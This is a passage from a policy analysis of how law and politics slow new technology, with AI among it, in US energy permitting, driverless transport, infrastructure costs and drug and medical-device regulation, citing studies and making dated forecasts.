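Congress and the president have been pushing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 cut some of the NRC's fees and required it to license reactors efficiently. In May 2025 Donald Trump ordered it to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite most of its regulations. Its staff took about 18 months, instead of the scheduled 27, to review the safety of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming, and the NRC approved construction in March 2026. Trump also dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025, which raised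 doubts about the agency's independence. A serious accident under weaker supervision could lead to stricter regulation, as the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did.

### The permitting law of December 2026

On December 3, 2026, Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which CBS News' *What to know about the bipartisan permitting reform law* (2026) calls the biggest overhaul of energy and infrastructure permitting in decades. The Senate passed it 62–33 on November 19. The House passed it 249–176 on December 1, with votes from 202 Republicans, 46 Democrats and an independent. Oil and gas companies, renewable energy developers and labour unions all supported it, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026).

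The law changes lawsuits more than it changes reviews:

- Opponents have 150 days to challenge a NEPA review in court, instead of up to six years.
- If a court finds a review inadequate, it can only send it back to the agency, and the project goes ahead in the meantime. Courts can no longer stop work temporarily because of a possible NEPA violation alone.
- Only people who commented during the public consultation may sue, only over an issue they raised themselves, and only if they face "direct harm".
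- Most cases start in the appeals court for the project's region, which removes one round of litigation. Gas projects and those under the Federal Power Act go to the appeals court in Washington.

The 150-day limit may matter least. Bookbinder (2026), an environmental lawyer who opposed the bill, wrote in a memo that groups already try to sue as quickly as possible. By contrast, the limit on remedies would have settled the James River case on the day of the ruling, because the towers would have kept their permit. Its effect on the Wisconsin line is less certain, because opponents there also relied on the law that protects wildlife refuges, and a judge could still stop a project under laws other than NEPA. Law360's *Permit Bill Speeds Up Project Fights With Appeals Court Push* reports that lawyers expect the move to appeals courts to reduce time in court but warn that it may not bring faster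 results.

The law also puts pressure on officials. Developers can ask a court to enforce review deadlines, and consultations on endangered species must now follow the same timetable. Under the bill as introduced, Bookbinder notes, senior staff who miss a deadline must spend at least half their working week fixing the delay, and the head of the agency may not travel more than 25 miles on official business until the review is out. An amendment applied the travel ban to the head of the Army Corps too, according to Democrats on the Senate's energy and environment committees. Agencies must rewrite their procedures by June 1, 2027. Such deadlines do not provide more staff, and an agency that hurries may produce a worse review, since a court can no longer cancel the permit.

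Other parts of the law deal with long power lines, which face the highest barriers. They extend federal authority over lines between states and change how regions plan and pay for them. The U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026) lists sections on faster grid connection, deadlines for some nuclear facilities, and a ban on the "right of first refusal", which lets a local utility claim a new line before competitors can bid. St. John (2026), in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*, reports that even environmental groups that fought the bill consider its grid reforms vital.

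Environmental groups objected mainly to the limits on courts. Sankar (2026) argues in *The permitting bill will let the Trump administration ignore NEPA* that NEPA will be almost impossible to enforce without real remedies, especially against an administration acting in bad faith. The objection is hard to dismiss, because NEPA requires only a proper review. House Democratic leaders exaggerated when they said the bill "eliminates judicial review", since courts can still order an agency to redo its work.

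Tribal governments gained some powers and lost others. They can lease their own land more freely, and a tribe's environmental review can replace some federal approvals. But the law narrows the projects and kinds of damage that federal agencies must examine under the National Historic Preservation Act. Johansson (2026) explains in *BAAJA and Tribal Sovereignty After Enactment* that this gives agencies more discretion at a stage that can determine whether they hear a tribe's concerns at all.

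States keep most of their power over energy projects on private land. The law leaves in place county bans on wind and solar farms and county moratoriums on data centres, and opponents can still sue under state environmental laws such as California's. States lose some influence over water. A state now needs "clear and convincing evidence" to refuse the water-quality certificate that many federal permits require, and it must decide within nine months on certain gas and transmission projects.

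A hostile president can still block projects. The Trump administration has held up wind farms, citing national security for the offshore ones, and Democratic negotiators paused the talks over this, according to IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty*. The final law makes it harder for agencies to withdraw permits, with exceptions for harm to health or the environment. This protects approved wind farms and gas pipelines alike from later policy changes, but it does less for developers who can't get a permit in the first place.

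### What the law could add to output

King, Bower and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, modelled the bill as introduced. They found that the law would nearly triple the recent pace of building transmission lines between regions and add between 17 and 249 GW of clean capacity by 2040, or about 1% to 20% of the present fleet. The range is wide because the result depends on gas prices, economic growth and the cost of renewable energy. NRDC, an environmental group that opposed the bill, objects in *BAAJA Electric Sector Modeling* (2026) that such models leave out tariffs and assume that federal obstruction of wind power stops. The lower half of the range is therefore more likely while the present administration is in office.

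The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the law could add up to half a percentage point to annual growth. This looks far too high. The administration expects $1.5 trillion of new energy investment. Spread over ten years, that would be about 0.5% of GDP each year. If none of it replaced other investment, GDP could be higher by about that much while the spending lasted, but growth would get that boost only in the first year. After that, if the new plants and lines earned a return of 10%, each year's investment would add about 0.05 percentage points to growth. The gain would be larger if an electricity shortage were holding up much more valuable investment, such as data centres.

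### The legal share, the delay and the direction of the rules

Law and politics probably account for about half of the extra time and cost of large American energy projects, with a range of a third to two thirds. The share is near the top of that range for long power lines, because the engineering is routine and most of the difficulty is getting several governments to agree. It is about 40% for nuclear plants and small for batteries. Like the housing figures, these are judgements rather than measurements.

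Legal and political barriers add roughly two to four years to a large project that starts today. The new law may remove about one of those years where federal review is the main obstacle. Approved projects facing a NEPA suit benefit immediately, but a power line that enters review under the new procedures in mid-2027 would get its permit in 2029 and start carrying electricity in 2031 or 2032. Large new nuclear plants are unlikely to supply much additional power before the late 2030s, whatever happens to the rules.

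Federal rules are loosening, and there is about an 85% chance that a large energy project will face fewer federal obstacles in 2036 than it did in 2024. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, but many of them also want more power lines, and Trump could veto a repeal of the looser rules. Local rules on wind and solar farms have been tightening, and the chance that they will be looser in 2036 is at most one in three. Developers will probably respond by building more in places like Texas, so local bans will change where power stations go more than how many the country builds.

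## Transport

Driverless taxis are the closest existing test of the claim that law will hold back AI. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, uses much the same software in every city it serves, but states and cities have very different rules.

### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026: *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 American cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as the year before (Hong, 2026: *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In California alone, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, by Hubbard's calculation from the state regulator's data (2026: *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), 50% more than a year earlier. The service is still small compared with the market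 it could enter, since New York City alone licenses more than 100,000 taxis and hire cars.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company's own analysis covers 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It compares the crashes Waymo must report to the federal road safety agency with police records of crashes involving human drivers on similar streets. Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 82% fewer with any injury.

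The 82% figure assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The comparison leaves out freeways, and analysts caution that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Deaths are too rare to compare, since human drivers at the national rate would have had only about three over the same distance. Even so, the record makes a ban hard to defend on safety grounds.

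Cities' other complaints include traffic jams on July 4 and malfunctions during a power outage (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*). Federal regulators are also trying to stop robotaxis from getting in the way of firefighters and police.

### Where driverless service is legal

About half the country permits driverless cars, according to Axios' *Why Waymo could face roadblocks* (2026). In some other states the law does not mention them, so companies are unsure whether they may operate.

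| Position in 2026 | Places |
|---|---|
| Waymo carries passengers without a driver | Arizona, California, Colorado, Florida, Georgia, Nevada, Tennessee, Texas |
| Bills to allow or expand driverless service failed | Illinois, Maryland, Minnesota, Missouri, Oregon, Virginia, Washington |
| The law requires a human operator | Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Washington, D.C. |

The last two rows cover about a quarter of the American population. Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) reports the failed bills, and Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*, a map of state laws, shows the three states that require an operator.

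Drivers' unions are the most effective opponents. The Teamsters, who represent many truck and delivery drivers, helped defeat bills in six of the seven states in the middle row, according to Pluribus News' *Teamsters pump the brakes on autonomous vehicle bills*. After labour groups objected, including a union that represents more than 70,000 app drivers, the governor of Massachusetts dropped a provision that would have legalised services like Waymo (Wilkins, 2026, *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*).

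New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed in January 2026 to let companies apply to run driverless services outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on February 19 (Bloomberg News, *New York’s Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion*, 2026). In the city, Waymo's permits to test eight cars with safety drivers expired at the end of March. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) names the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions as opponents there. Waymo spent $1.1 million on lobbying in the state in the first half of the year, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026), and a new campaign group backed by the company started work in September.

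Better safety data may not win over these opponents. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that people worried more about lost jobs than about safety, and 85% expected driverless cars to put ride-hailing and delivery drivers out of work. Some companies also want rules that would hurt their rivals. Uber is lobbying for laws that would require networks to include human drivers, which would slow Waymo. A New Jersey bill would require two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would exclude Tesla because its cars use only cameras.

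### Separating law from technology and cost

| City | Law allowed paid driverless rides | Anyone could take one | Main obstacle before that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | By 2018 | October 2020 | Technology |
| San Francisco | August 2023 | June 2024 | Technology until about 2022, then permits |
| Houston | 2017 | August 2026 | Technology until about 2024, then cars and preparation |
| New York City | Not yet | Not yet | Technology until about 2025, law since then |

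The dates in the last column are judgements. Waymo asked in December 2022 for permission to charge for rides without a safety driver in San Francisco, and California agreed eight months later. Texas legalised driverless cars in 2017 and barred its cities from regulating them, but Houston had no service open to everyone until nine years later.

Waymo has grown large in California despite the state's demanding permits. Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars in the San Francisco area and 900 in Los Angeles, compared with about 100 in Dallas and just over 50 in Houston. By these estimates, California has more than half of the fleet. So far, permits that a company can obtain have limited deployment much less than rules it cannot meet, such as New York's requirement for a human operator.

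Where the service is legal, cost is now the main limit. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Almost 48% of the miles Waymo drove in California that quarter were without a passenger, and remote staff helped a car about four times for every hundred rides. The technology also still has gaps. Waymo halted its freeway trips for more than two months, until the end of July.

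Waymo has only 4,000 cars, so a ban in New York mostly sends cars to other cities instead of reducing the national total. That will change as the fleet grows. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may already have more cars in California than riders need, which is one possible reason for the miles they drive empty. If so, Waymo is starting to lose rides because it can't operate in some cities. By 2028, law could be the main obstacle to robotaxi service for the quarter of Americans who live in places that have not allowed it.

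Britain passed a law on automated vehicles in 2024 but does not expect its full approval system to be working until the second half of 2027. Waymo plans to start service in London and Munich. In China, Baidu was already giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, with permits from city governments that want the industry to grow.

### Driverless trucks

Aurora, an American company, began carrying freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put an observer back in the cab at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer. The observer did not drive. At the end of that year Aurora still had only a handful of trucks that could work without a driver, so technology and manufacturing were limiting it more than Texas law was.

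Some rules have hindered driverless trucks. California barred driverless vehicles weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, and its motor vehicle agency did not propose letting companies test them until 2025. Federal rules require the driver of a broken-down truck to set out warning triangles, which a truck with no one aboard can't do. Regulators refused in December 2024 to accept flashing lights on the cab instead, then granted Aurora a temporary waiver in October 2025. Driverless trucks face public wariness and lawsuits as they move from testing to regular use, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

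Automating heavy trucks would affect the economy more than automating taxis, but the effect would still be modest. About two million Americans drive heavy trucks, and at a typical wage of $57,000 they earn about 0.4% of GDP. If machines replaced all of them over ten years and the drivers found equally productive work, growth would rise by about 0.04 percentage points a year. Driverless trucks would add something more because they could run day and night, while federal law limits a human driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a break of at least 10 hours.

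### Train crews and track inspection

The mining company Rio Tinto has run iron-ore trains with nobody on board in Western Australia since 2018. Driverless trains would be harder to run in the United States, because Rio Tinto's line crosses nearly empty country while American railways have about 200,000 road crossings. Running a train with a crew of one is easier. Many European freight trains have only a driver, and the main American lines now have equipment that stops a train if the driver misses a signal.

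In April 2024 the Biden administration required at least two people on most trains, with exceptions mainly for small railways. Supporters cited the February 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, although that train had three people aboard. Even without the federal rule, union contracts would require a railway to get the unions' agreement before cutting crews. In 2014 conductors at BNSF, one of the largest railways, voted down a deal that would have allowed one-person crews on some trains. The second crew member probably costs the large railways about $3 billion a year, or 0.01% of GDP.

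Track inspection is a clearer case of law lagging behind technology. Instruments on an ordinary freight train can measure the shape of the track as the train runs, but federal rules dating from 1971 require people to inspect busy lines as often as twice a week. BNSF won permission in 2018 to test fewer visual inspections. The Federal Railroad Administration later refused to extend the programme to more of BNSF's lines, but an appeals court threw out that refusal in 2023. In December 2025 the agency let railways that use the instruments cut visual inspections to once a week, though they had asked for twice a month.

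Chaudhri and colleagues write that regulation slowed this technology "despite demonstrated benefits", citing research by McLaughlin, one of the paper's co-authors. The delay is real, but the instruments, which detect rails that have moved out of line, do not fully replace an inspector, who can also notice a blocked drain or a rotten tie.

### The dockworkers' dispute of 2024–25

Rotterdam opened an automated container terminal in 1993, and several Chinese ports now use driverless vehicles to move containers between ships and storage yards. No American law forbids such automation, but on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts the barrier is the contract between port employers and the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union.

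About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on October 1, 2024. They returned after three days with a promised pay rise of about 62% over six years but no agreement on automation. Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union in December and said the money saved by machines was nowhere near the harm they did to workers. The final contract, which members approved in February 2025, keeps the ban on fully automated terminals until September 2030. Employers may add partly automated cranes but must also guarantee jobs.

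West Coast employers, who have a looser contract, won the right to automate in 2008, but only a handful of terminals have done so. The consultancy McKinsey reported in 2018 that automated ports had lower running costs but were 7–15% less productive than conventional ones, and a 2021 study by the International Transport Forum found that automated ports were not generally more productive. The equipment is expensive and is most profitable at new terminals where wages are high. The East Coast union has certainly blocked some profitable projects, but its ban probably explains less than half of the gap between American ports and the fastest Asian ones, which also work longer hours and have more cranes per ship.

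### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested public tolerance by having military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. By the end, about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973.

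The ban on supersonic flight over the United States limited speed rather than noise, so a manufacturer that invented a quiet supersonic aircraft still could not have flown it there. This removed most of the reason to invent one. Fuel costs also limited supersonic travel, even where it was allowed. Concorde, the British and French airliner, flew supersonically over the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003, but it was so expensive to fuel that airlines flew only 14 of them.

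In January 2025 a small test aircraft built by the American company Boom broke the sound barrier without an audible boom reaching the ground. When an aircraft flies high and only slightly faster than sound, warmer air below can bend its shock wave back upwards. In June, Trump ordered the FAA to repeal its ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days and to replace it with final noise standards within two years. A later president could reverse the order, and Dourado had argued in 2023 that Congress should legalise such flights instead of leaving the matter to the FAA.

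No supersonic airliner has followed. Boom once planned to carry passengers in 2023 and now aims for about the end of the decade. It still has to finish its engine, and in December 2025 it began selling a version as a generator for data centres to help pay for the aircraft. NASA's quieter test plane, the X-59, first flew in October 2025. The law stopped being the main obstacle once repeal became likely, but after half a century without a market, the industry had little to build on.

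### Why roads and subways cost so much

Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow studied why Interstate highways became so expensive in *Infrastructure Costs* (2023). They used state spending records from the start of the programme in 1956 to calculate spending per completed mile. Adjusted for inflation, a mile cost more than three times as much in the 1980s as in the 1960s.

Slopes, wetlands and population density account for little of the increase in cost per mile, so states building the easiest miles first does not explain much of it. Construction wages and material prices barely rose faster than inflation. Rising incomes and house prices can statistically account for about half of the increase, and the link between income and cost became much stronger after about 1970.

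Brooks and Liscow favor an explanation they call "citizen voice". Environmental review began in 1970, and in 1971 the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge a highway through a park in Memphis. Residents could now demand noise walls, detours and extra bridges, and richer residents were better at getting them. Three wide landscaped decks cross Interstate 696 near Detroit, which did not fully open until 1989, so that Orthodox Jewish residents can walk to synagogue.

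The timing supports this account, as do the more winding routes and additional bridges on later highways. This evidence is not proof, because much else changed around 1970, including what Americans could afford. Some of the extra money bought things that people value but GDP leaves out, such as less traffic noise at night from noise walls.

The Transit Costs Project, a research group at New York University, compared urban rail lines in dozens of countries. The first part of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost about $4.5 billion for less than two miles and three new stations. Eric Goldwyn, Alon Levy and colleagues estimated in the project's 2023 final report that this part cost 8 to 12 times as much as a similar line would in the lower-cost countries they studied, including Italy, Sweden and Turkey.

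They traced the difference mostly to decisions by the agencies and their contractors, and a small part of it to environmental lawsuits. New York dug stations much larger than the trains needed, partly because each department wanted its own rooms. Labour made up 40–60% of the cost, compared with 19–30% in the cheaper countries, mainly because contractors used more workers for the same job. The transit agency also had too few engineers of its own to question its consultants, and contractors charged extra for the risk of dealing with it.

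Sweden and Italy have strong unions and strict environmental laws, so these alone cannot explain New York's costs. Many of the causes are still political, because elected officials set agency budgets and approve labour agreements, but repealing a law would not fix them. The new federal permitting law may shorten some lawsuits over roads and rail, but it will not reduce the size of stations.

American governments spend roughly $150 billion a year on building and rebuilding highways, about half a percent of GDP. Halving the cost per mile would free about a quarter of a percent of GDP, a one-time gain, or buy twice as much road for the same money.

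### How much is law, and where the rules are heading

The shares in this paragraph are again judgements. Law and politics probably account for about a third of the slowness in transport, but the share could be anywhere from a fifth to a half. It is about a fifth for driverless taxis so far, because the technology was not ready until recently and the cars are still scarce. It is closer to half for highways, if Brooks and Liscow are right about citizens' influence.

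Driverless taxis will probably arrive about five years late in places that do not yet allow them, and with little or no delay elsewhere. Weighted by population, the average delay across the country is a little over a year. Legal barriers probably delay large driverless truck fleets by two or three years, because a long route needs the permission of every state it crosses. The dockworkers' contract blocks full automation at the Atlantic and Gulf ports at least until it expires in 2030.

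The Trump administration is loosening federal rules by rewriting safety standards for cars without steering wheels or pedals, but Congress has not passed a national law on driverless vehicles. There is about a 90% chance that more states will allow driverless taxis in 2036 than today, and perhaps a 60% chance that New York City will have a full service by then. Rules that protect existing jobs on trains and docks are less likely to change because both parties want those workers' votes. There is about a 40% chance that these rules will be much looser by 2036.

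## Health care and new medicines

AI could make health care more productive by helping companies find better drugs or by doing some of the work of doctors and nurses. Different laws govern drugs and care, and delays in each have different causes.

### From a molecule to a medicine

A drug company looks for a molecule that acts on a disease and tests it in cells and animals. Phase 1 trials then check safety and dose in a few dozen people. Phase 2 trials look for signs that the drug works in a few hundred patients, and Phase 3 trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a larger group. Finally, the FDA reviews the results.

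*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimated the length, cost and success rate of these stages for 2000–2018, but did not cover the search for the molecule. *Accelerating Therapeutics for Opportunities in Medicine* puts all the work before human trials at five and a half years, which leaves about 35 months for the search.

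| Stage | Months until the next stage | Cost of one attempt | Chance of moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and designing a molecule | 35 | | |
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | $12 million | 68% |
| Phase 1 | 17 | $7 million | 60% |
| Phase 2 | 27 | $21 million | 36% |
| Phase 3 | 26 | $89 million | 66% |
| FDA review | 16 | $3 million | 88% |

If AI could design a suitable molecule instantly and nothing else changed, the total time to develop a new drug would fall by 23%, from 12.7 years to 9.8. *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), an article in Applied Clinical Trials by an executive at the trial company IQVIA, reports that clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024. At that pace, the saving would be under a fifth.

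If AI made drug design instant, new drugs would arrive earlier, but this would be a one-time shift. The number of new drugs each year would rise only if more candidates entered trials or more of them succeeded.

Failures account for most of the expense of developing a drug, because only 8.5% of the molecules that enter laboratory and animal tests reach the market. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a successful drug costs $173 million, including studies after approval. Adding the failures raises the cost to $516 million, and allowing investors an 11% return raises it to $879 million. The FDA review makes up 3% of the $879 million. The consultancy Deloitte estimates the cost at $2.67 billion per drug in 2025.

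Dourado cites a cost of $500,000 per patient for clinical trials, which looks unusually high. Sertkaya and colleagues found average costs per patient of $53,000 in Phase 3 and $81,000 in Phase 1, although their data end in 2018 and early trials for blood diseases averaged $349,000.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

AI has made early research faster. Insilico Medicine took about 18 months, instead of the usual four to five years, to choose a target and design a drug for a lung-scarring disease, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*. The drug entered human trials in 2021. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, which Insilico published in 2025, lung capacity rose slightly at the highest dose and fell in the placebo group. Scientific Computing World reported in 2026 that no AI-discovered drug had yet completed its trials and reached patients.

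Drugs developed with AI have so far done well in Phase 1 trials but no better than other drugs in Phase 2. Roland (2026), in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs*, reports that among small companies, 75% of drugs developed with AI recently passed Phase 1, well above the rate for similar companies that didn't use it. The sample is small, and too few of these drugs have finished Phase 3 to judge their results there. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* adds that most AI programmes worked on well-understood diseases, with chemistry that was unlikely to cause safety problems, so AI may explain only part of the success in Phase 1.

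Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug molecule behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing molecules that do. Phase 2 trials test whether acting on the chosen target helps patients, which AI can't yet predict reliably.

Based on Sertkaya's figures, raising the Phase 1 success rate from 60% to 75% would cut the cost per approved drug by about 7.5%, and raising the Phase 2 rate from 36% to 50% would cut it by 16%. This cost includes failures but not investors' returns. Szalay writes in an essay for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, that reducing the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. Based on Sertkaya's figures, the saving would be about 30%.

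### Who sets the pace of trials

Faster FDA reviews have not shortened drug development much. After 1992 the agency used fees from drug companies to hire more reviewers, and by 2005–07 it took 1.1 years on average to approve a drug. But trials had become longer, so trials and approval together still took about eight years, according to Medical Xpress' *New drug development still takes 8 years despite faster FDA review* (2009).

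Some of the time it takes to develop a drug depends on biology, since showing that a drug prevents heart attacks over three years takes at least three years. Companies also struggle to find patients, and enrolment took 16.3 months in 2025, up from 14.9 the year before. Companies cause other delays themselves. IQVIA (2025) found that gaps between trials add 17 months to a typical programme. The FDA has no quota for approvals, unlike the limit of fifty a year that Cowen imagines.

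The FDA affects the length of trials indirectly, because it decides how much proof a company needs. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, analysed 405 drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020. A typical drug took 9.1 years from the first human trial to approval. Drugs with accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, took three years less (margin of error 1.5 to 4.5 years). This route is open only to drugs for serious diseases, and some of those would have moved quickly anyway, so the rule probably explains only part of the difference.

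Even without the FDA, companies would still run many trials, because insurers also want evidence. In 2021 the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab despite conflicting trial results. Medicare refused to pay for it outside studies, few patients took it, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

### Fewer drugs per research dollar

The number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, according to the drug-industry analyst Jack Scannell. In 2012 Scannell and three co-authors named this decline Eroom's law, spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law describes how computer chips keep improving. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, which summarizes their paper, reports that the number halved roughly every nine years.

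Scannell and his co-authors partly blamed the decline in new drugs per dollar of research spending on regulators, who add requirements after each scandal and rarely remove any. They also pointed out that a new drug has to beat older ones that are now cheap. Companies, they added, overspent and relied too heavily on testing huge numbers of molecules. No single law explains a decline that lasted sixty years. The decline stopped around 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases and cancers, for which the FDA often accepts smaller trials.

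Eroom's law gives reason for caution about AI, because drug research became less productive even as the tools of early research improved enormously. In a later paper, Scannell and Jim Bosley calculated that a small improvement in how well laboratory and animal tests predict results in people can be worth more than testing ten times as many molecules. AI would therefore help most if it could predict which drugs will work in patients.

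### The 1962 drug law

In 1962, Congress first required companies to prove that new drugs work, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. The number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. In the best-known study of the law, published in 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many new drugs there would have been without it. He concluded that the law explained the whole drop. He found little sign that it had kept useless drugs off the market, and estimated that the net harm to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

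Critics doubted both findings. The number of new drugs had already begun to fall before 1962. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof that drugs worked. They found in 1978 that new drugs per research dollar had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, the American rules cut research productivity roughly in half, and other causes account for the rest of the decline. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products from before 1962 and judged some 30% of them ineffective, which suggests that Peltzman underestimated the benefits of the rules.

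### Covid-19 vaccines

In January 2020 the American company Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence. The FDA did not authorise the vaccine until December 18, eleven months later, though that was far faster than the previous record of about four years, for the mumps vaccine.

The FDA still required large trials of the Covid-19 vaccines. Moderna tested its vaccine on 30,000 people, and Pfizer and BioNTech tested theirs on about 44,000. The time savings came from overlapping the trial phases and from an American government programme that spent more than $10 billion, much of it on doses that might have proved useless. The FDA also reviewed Pfizer's application in three weeks.

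The speed of Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine development would be hard to repeat for other drugs. Covid-19 was spreading so fast that Pfizer's trial recorded the 170 infections it needed in less than four months. Volunteers were plentiful, and scientists had already studied related viruses for years. More money and overlapping phases could speed up many other trials, but few companies will build a factory before the trials are finished for a drug that has a one-in-eight chance of approval when it enters Phase 1.

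Britain's Recovery trial is a better guide to ordinary medicine. Its organisers simplified the paperwork and recruited patients on normal hospital wards, enrolling the first one nine days after drafting the plan. In about 100 days they found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among Covid-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. They did this without new drug legislation, which suggests that administrative habits cause much of the usual delay.

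### Looser rules and fewer staff at the FDA

In 2025 the FDA began offering reviews of one to two months for drugs it considers national priorities. Its leaders said in February 2026 that they would normally require one large trial instead of two. In June the US health department announced Operation TrialBlazer, a plan to speed up trials. As part of the plan, the FDA spelled out what manufacturing data a company needs before testing a drug on people. Many companies had sent more than necessary, and the FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) says providing only the required data can save 6 to 12 months.

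The administration worries about losing trials to China. Phase 1 can take up to two years in the United States but takes nine months in China, according to the FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026). In September the agency launched a pilot in which research institutions help companies prepare for their first human trials (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). But the FDA also blames the delays on ethics boards, contracts with hospitals and slow enrolment, which its reviewers can't fix.

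Staff shortages at the FDA could cancel out some of these gains. The agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026, after a mass departure the year before (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Some analysts expect it to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, December 1, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

### Licensing, liability, devices and payment

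According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump* (2025), health and social care now provides close to 15% of jobs in some rich countries, and employment in the sector has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. AI can already do some of this work, such as writing up notes after an appointment, without special permission. Treating patients is harder to automate, partly because of four kinds of rules.

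American states license doctors and nurses, and generally let only licensed people diagnose or prescribe. Rules on nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, suggest how much such restrictions raise prices. About half the states let these nurses work without a doctor's supervision. Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that this independence lowered the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, with no measurable change in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. AI could lower prices further because it is not paid a salary.

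Liability discourages hospitals from letting AI act alone. Patients can sue doctors for following bad advice from software or for ignoring good advice, and courts have decided few such cases. The total cost of malpractice liability is fairly small, though. Michelle Mello and colleagues estimated in 2010 that lawsuits, insurance and the unnecessary tests doctors order to protect themselves came to 2.4% of American health spending.

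The FDA treats most software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. It had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, 76% of them in radiology, according to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* (Baser, 2026). Annual authorisations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Device approval has therefore not stopped AI from reading scans. But it is a poor fit for general chatbots, because companies normally test a device for a specific use, and a chatbot can answer almost any medical question.

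Payment rules probably hold back approved devices more. Insurers usually pay for listed services, so a clinic that buys AI software may earn nothing extra from using it. Kevin Wu and colleagues searched American insurance claims up to 2023 and found only two kinds of AI service with more than 10,000 claims, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease, although hundreds of AI devices already had FDA authorisation. Governments have also limited how insurers use AI. Baser notes that private plans within Medicare may not refuse to admit a patient because of an algorithm alone, and that California requires a licensed physician to review decisions about whether care is necessary.

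### The Swedish mammography trial

In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the results of a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In one group, AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe.

In a screening trial, radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for those without it, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the work of reading images by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The trial has not yet shown that AI saves lives, and it tested one system in one country. Still, few uses of AI in medicine have such strong evidence of both better results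 and less work.

Breast-screening programmes have adopted AI unevenly. Denmark's capital region has used it since 2021, and some Swedish clinics have since 2023. England is running a trial with nearly 700,000 women before deciding whether to adopt it. Denmark and Sweden follow the same European device rules as neighbours that have adopted AI more slowly, so those rules can't be the main obstacle. In the United States, a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader for AI to replace, and federal law requires a qualified doctor to interpret every image. Some American clinics offer an AI check for about $40 extra.

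### Utah's prescriptions and Illinois's therapy ban

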